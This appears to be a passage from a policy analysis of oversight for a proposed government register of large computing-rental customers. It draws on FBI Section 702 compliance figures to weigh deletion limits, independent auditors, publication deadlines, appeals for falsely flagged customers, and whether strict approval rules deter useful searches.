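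It seems reasonable for the government to delete a customer's records two years after the customer's last large rental, with exceptions only for a named open case. The surveillance court imposed a similar two-year limit on upstream internet data in 2011. An obvious objection is that a shell company's old rentals become relevant only after someone exposes the company. Under a mixed arrangement, the provider might still have those records after the government had deleted its own copy.

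Deletion deadlines also need testing, because a coding error can stop deletion without anyone noticing, as one did at the FBI. An auditor could add invented customers to the register and check whether their records remain after the deletion date, which would take little effort.

Auditors need their own access to the system. The Justice Department's lawyers have no access of their own to the FBI's main database. They discovered the filter while watching FBI staff at work, as they sometimes do during field visits, and no log they received would have revealed it. The Brennan Center concludes from the filter cases that the FBI and the Justice Department cannot police themselves, and it wants judges to approve access to Americans' messages. A register more urgently needs an auditor whom the President cannot dismiss.

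GAO is one candidate, since only Congress can remove its head. But intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits, and the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. GAO could therefore inspect and report, but it probably could not block a search. Judges could block one, though they have no staff to read logs.

Congress could also require the register to close if nobody had completed an audit in the previous year. This would prevent a repeat of what happened with the oversight board, whose work slowed while the surveillance continued. But a hostile Senate could then shut down the register by refusing to confirm auditors, and a hostile President could do so by dismissing them. That is a serious risk if the register is valuable. A grace period of perhaps six months would reduce it, and the threat of closure would give both sides a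 reason to fill the posts.

### Publication and appeals

Agencies that meet publication deadlines tend to use all the time they have. The surveillance court rejected the first drug-trafficking rules on 20 February 2025, and according to ODNI the ruling was released on 19 August, the last day of the 180-day deadline. Baratta reported in September that the government had missed the same deadline for the March 2026 ruling. The law governing a register should therefore set a consequence for missing the deadline, such as suspending any new type of search until the ruling that approved it is public.

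The auditor, not the agency, should publish yearly figures for the customers reported, the records opened, the flags that turned out to be wrong and the requests that supervisors refused. The FBI has resisted counting such refusals for its own sensitive searches. Detailed figures for a small register might reveal that the government is investigating a particular country's firms, but rounding the numbers would help. Providers need to know the threshold to apply it, though some officials would prefer to keep it secret so that customers could not stay just below it.

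Appeals matter most when a false match has consequences. Under the January draft, the Commerce Department could ban a customer for malicious cyber activity without hearing its side. If it banned everyone the system flagged in the worked example, 1,996 innocent customers would lose their service, compared with 18 under the threshold. The department could easily give 18 customers a decent appeal, but it would need something like a small court to hear 1,996.

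A register should avoid the flaw in the complaints process for Europeans, which sends the same letter to people who win and people who lose. It could allow any customer, including a foreign company, to learn the reason for a ban and respond to it before an independent official. Investigators would have reason to worry about warning the guilty while an inquiry is still secret, but a company that has just lost access to its chips already knows that something is wrong. If the government is only watching a customer, a judge could approve a delay in notifying them.

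### Whether heavy rules deter useful searches

All this would make a register slower to use, and some experts on Section 702 think its rules already go too far. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff count three reviews of every FBI search for an American, one before it and two after, and worry that agents are not running searches that could reveal a threat. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, highlighted this concern in a favourable summary of their report. ODNI attributes the lower number of searches partly to "individual caution". Requests for the most sensitive searches sometimes wait weeks or months for an answer.

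The FBI's searches for Americans and for foreigners had similar error rates, which gives the sceptics some unexpected support. In the year after April 2024, 68 of its 9,089 searches for Americans, or about 0.75%, failed the legal test, although an attorney was supposed to approve each one. Justice Department lawyers also checked 10,667 searches that staff had labelled as concerning foreigners, which generally need no approval. Excluding 64 that were really about Americans, 85 of these searches, or about 0.8%, broke the rules. Half of those 85 came from one person who was clearing out spam.

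So the extra approval may be contributing less to the improvement than it appears to. The default setting and the yearly training apply to both kinds of search and may explain most of it. The comparison is rough, because the foreign searches came from only part of the bureau and auditors had no written reasons to judge them by. It also covers only ordinary searches, not batch jobs, which went badly wrong before attorneys began approving them.

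There is less evidence that the rules have made the country less safe. The accounts of reluctance are all second-hand. Searches for Americans rose by about a third in 2025 under the same rules, and sensitive searches, such as those for politicians and journalists, more than tripled. This suggests that some of the caution was temporary. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) counts 56 changes to Section 702 in the 2024 act and reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the numbers mean. The totals also leave out the unlogged filter searches, as Goitein testified in January 2026.

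Strict rules would be workable for a small register. If the form and the approval took an hour per search, the FBI's 9,089 searches would take five people about a year. At that rate, following up 113 flagged customers would take one person less than three weeks, while following up the 2,186 flags from the full list would take more than a year. Strict rules would therefore be a much heavier burden on a register without a threshold, and officials would soon ask Congress to relax them.

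Two inexpensive measures would address much of the remaining worry. The first is a practice system where staff could learn to search without risking a violation, which nearly every witness the inspector general interviewed wanted. The FBI's database is too old to include one, but a new register could have a practice copy full of invented customers from its first day. The second is an audit of missed searches. The FBI's overseers carefully count improper searches but have never tried to count the missing ones, which auditors could look for by reviewing closed investigations for searches that somebody should have run and did not.
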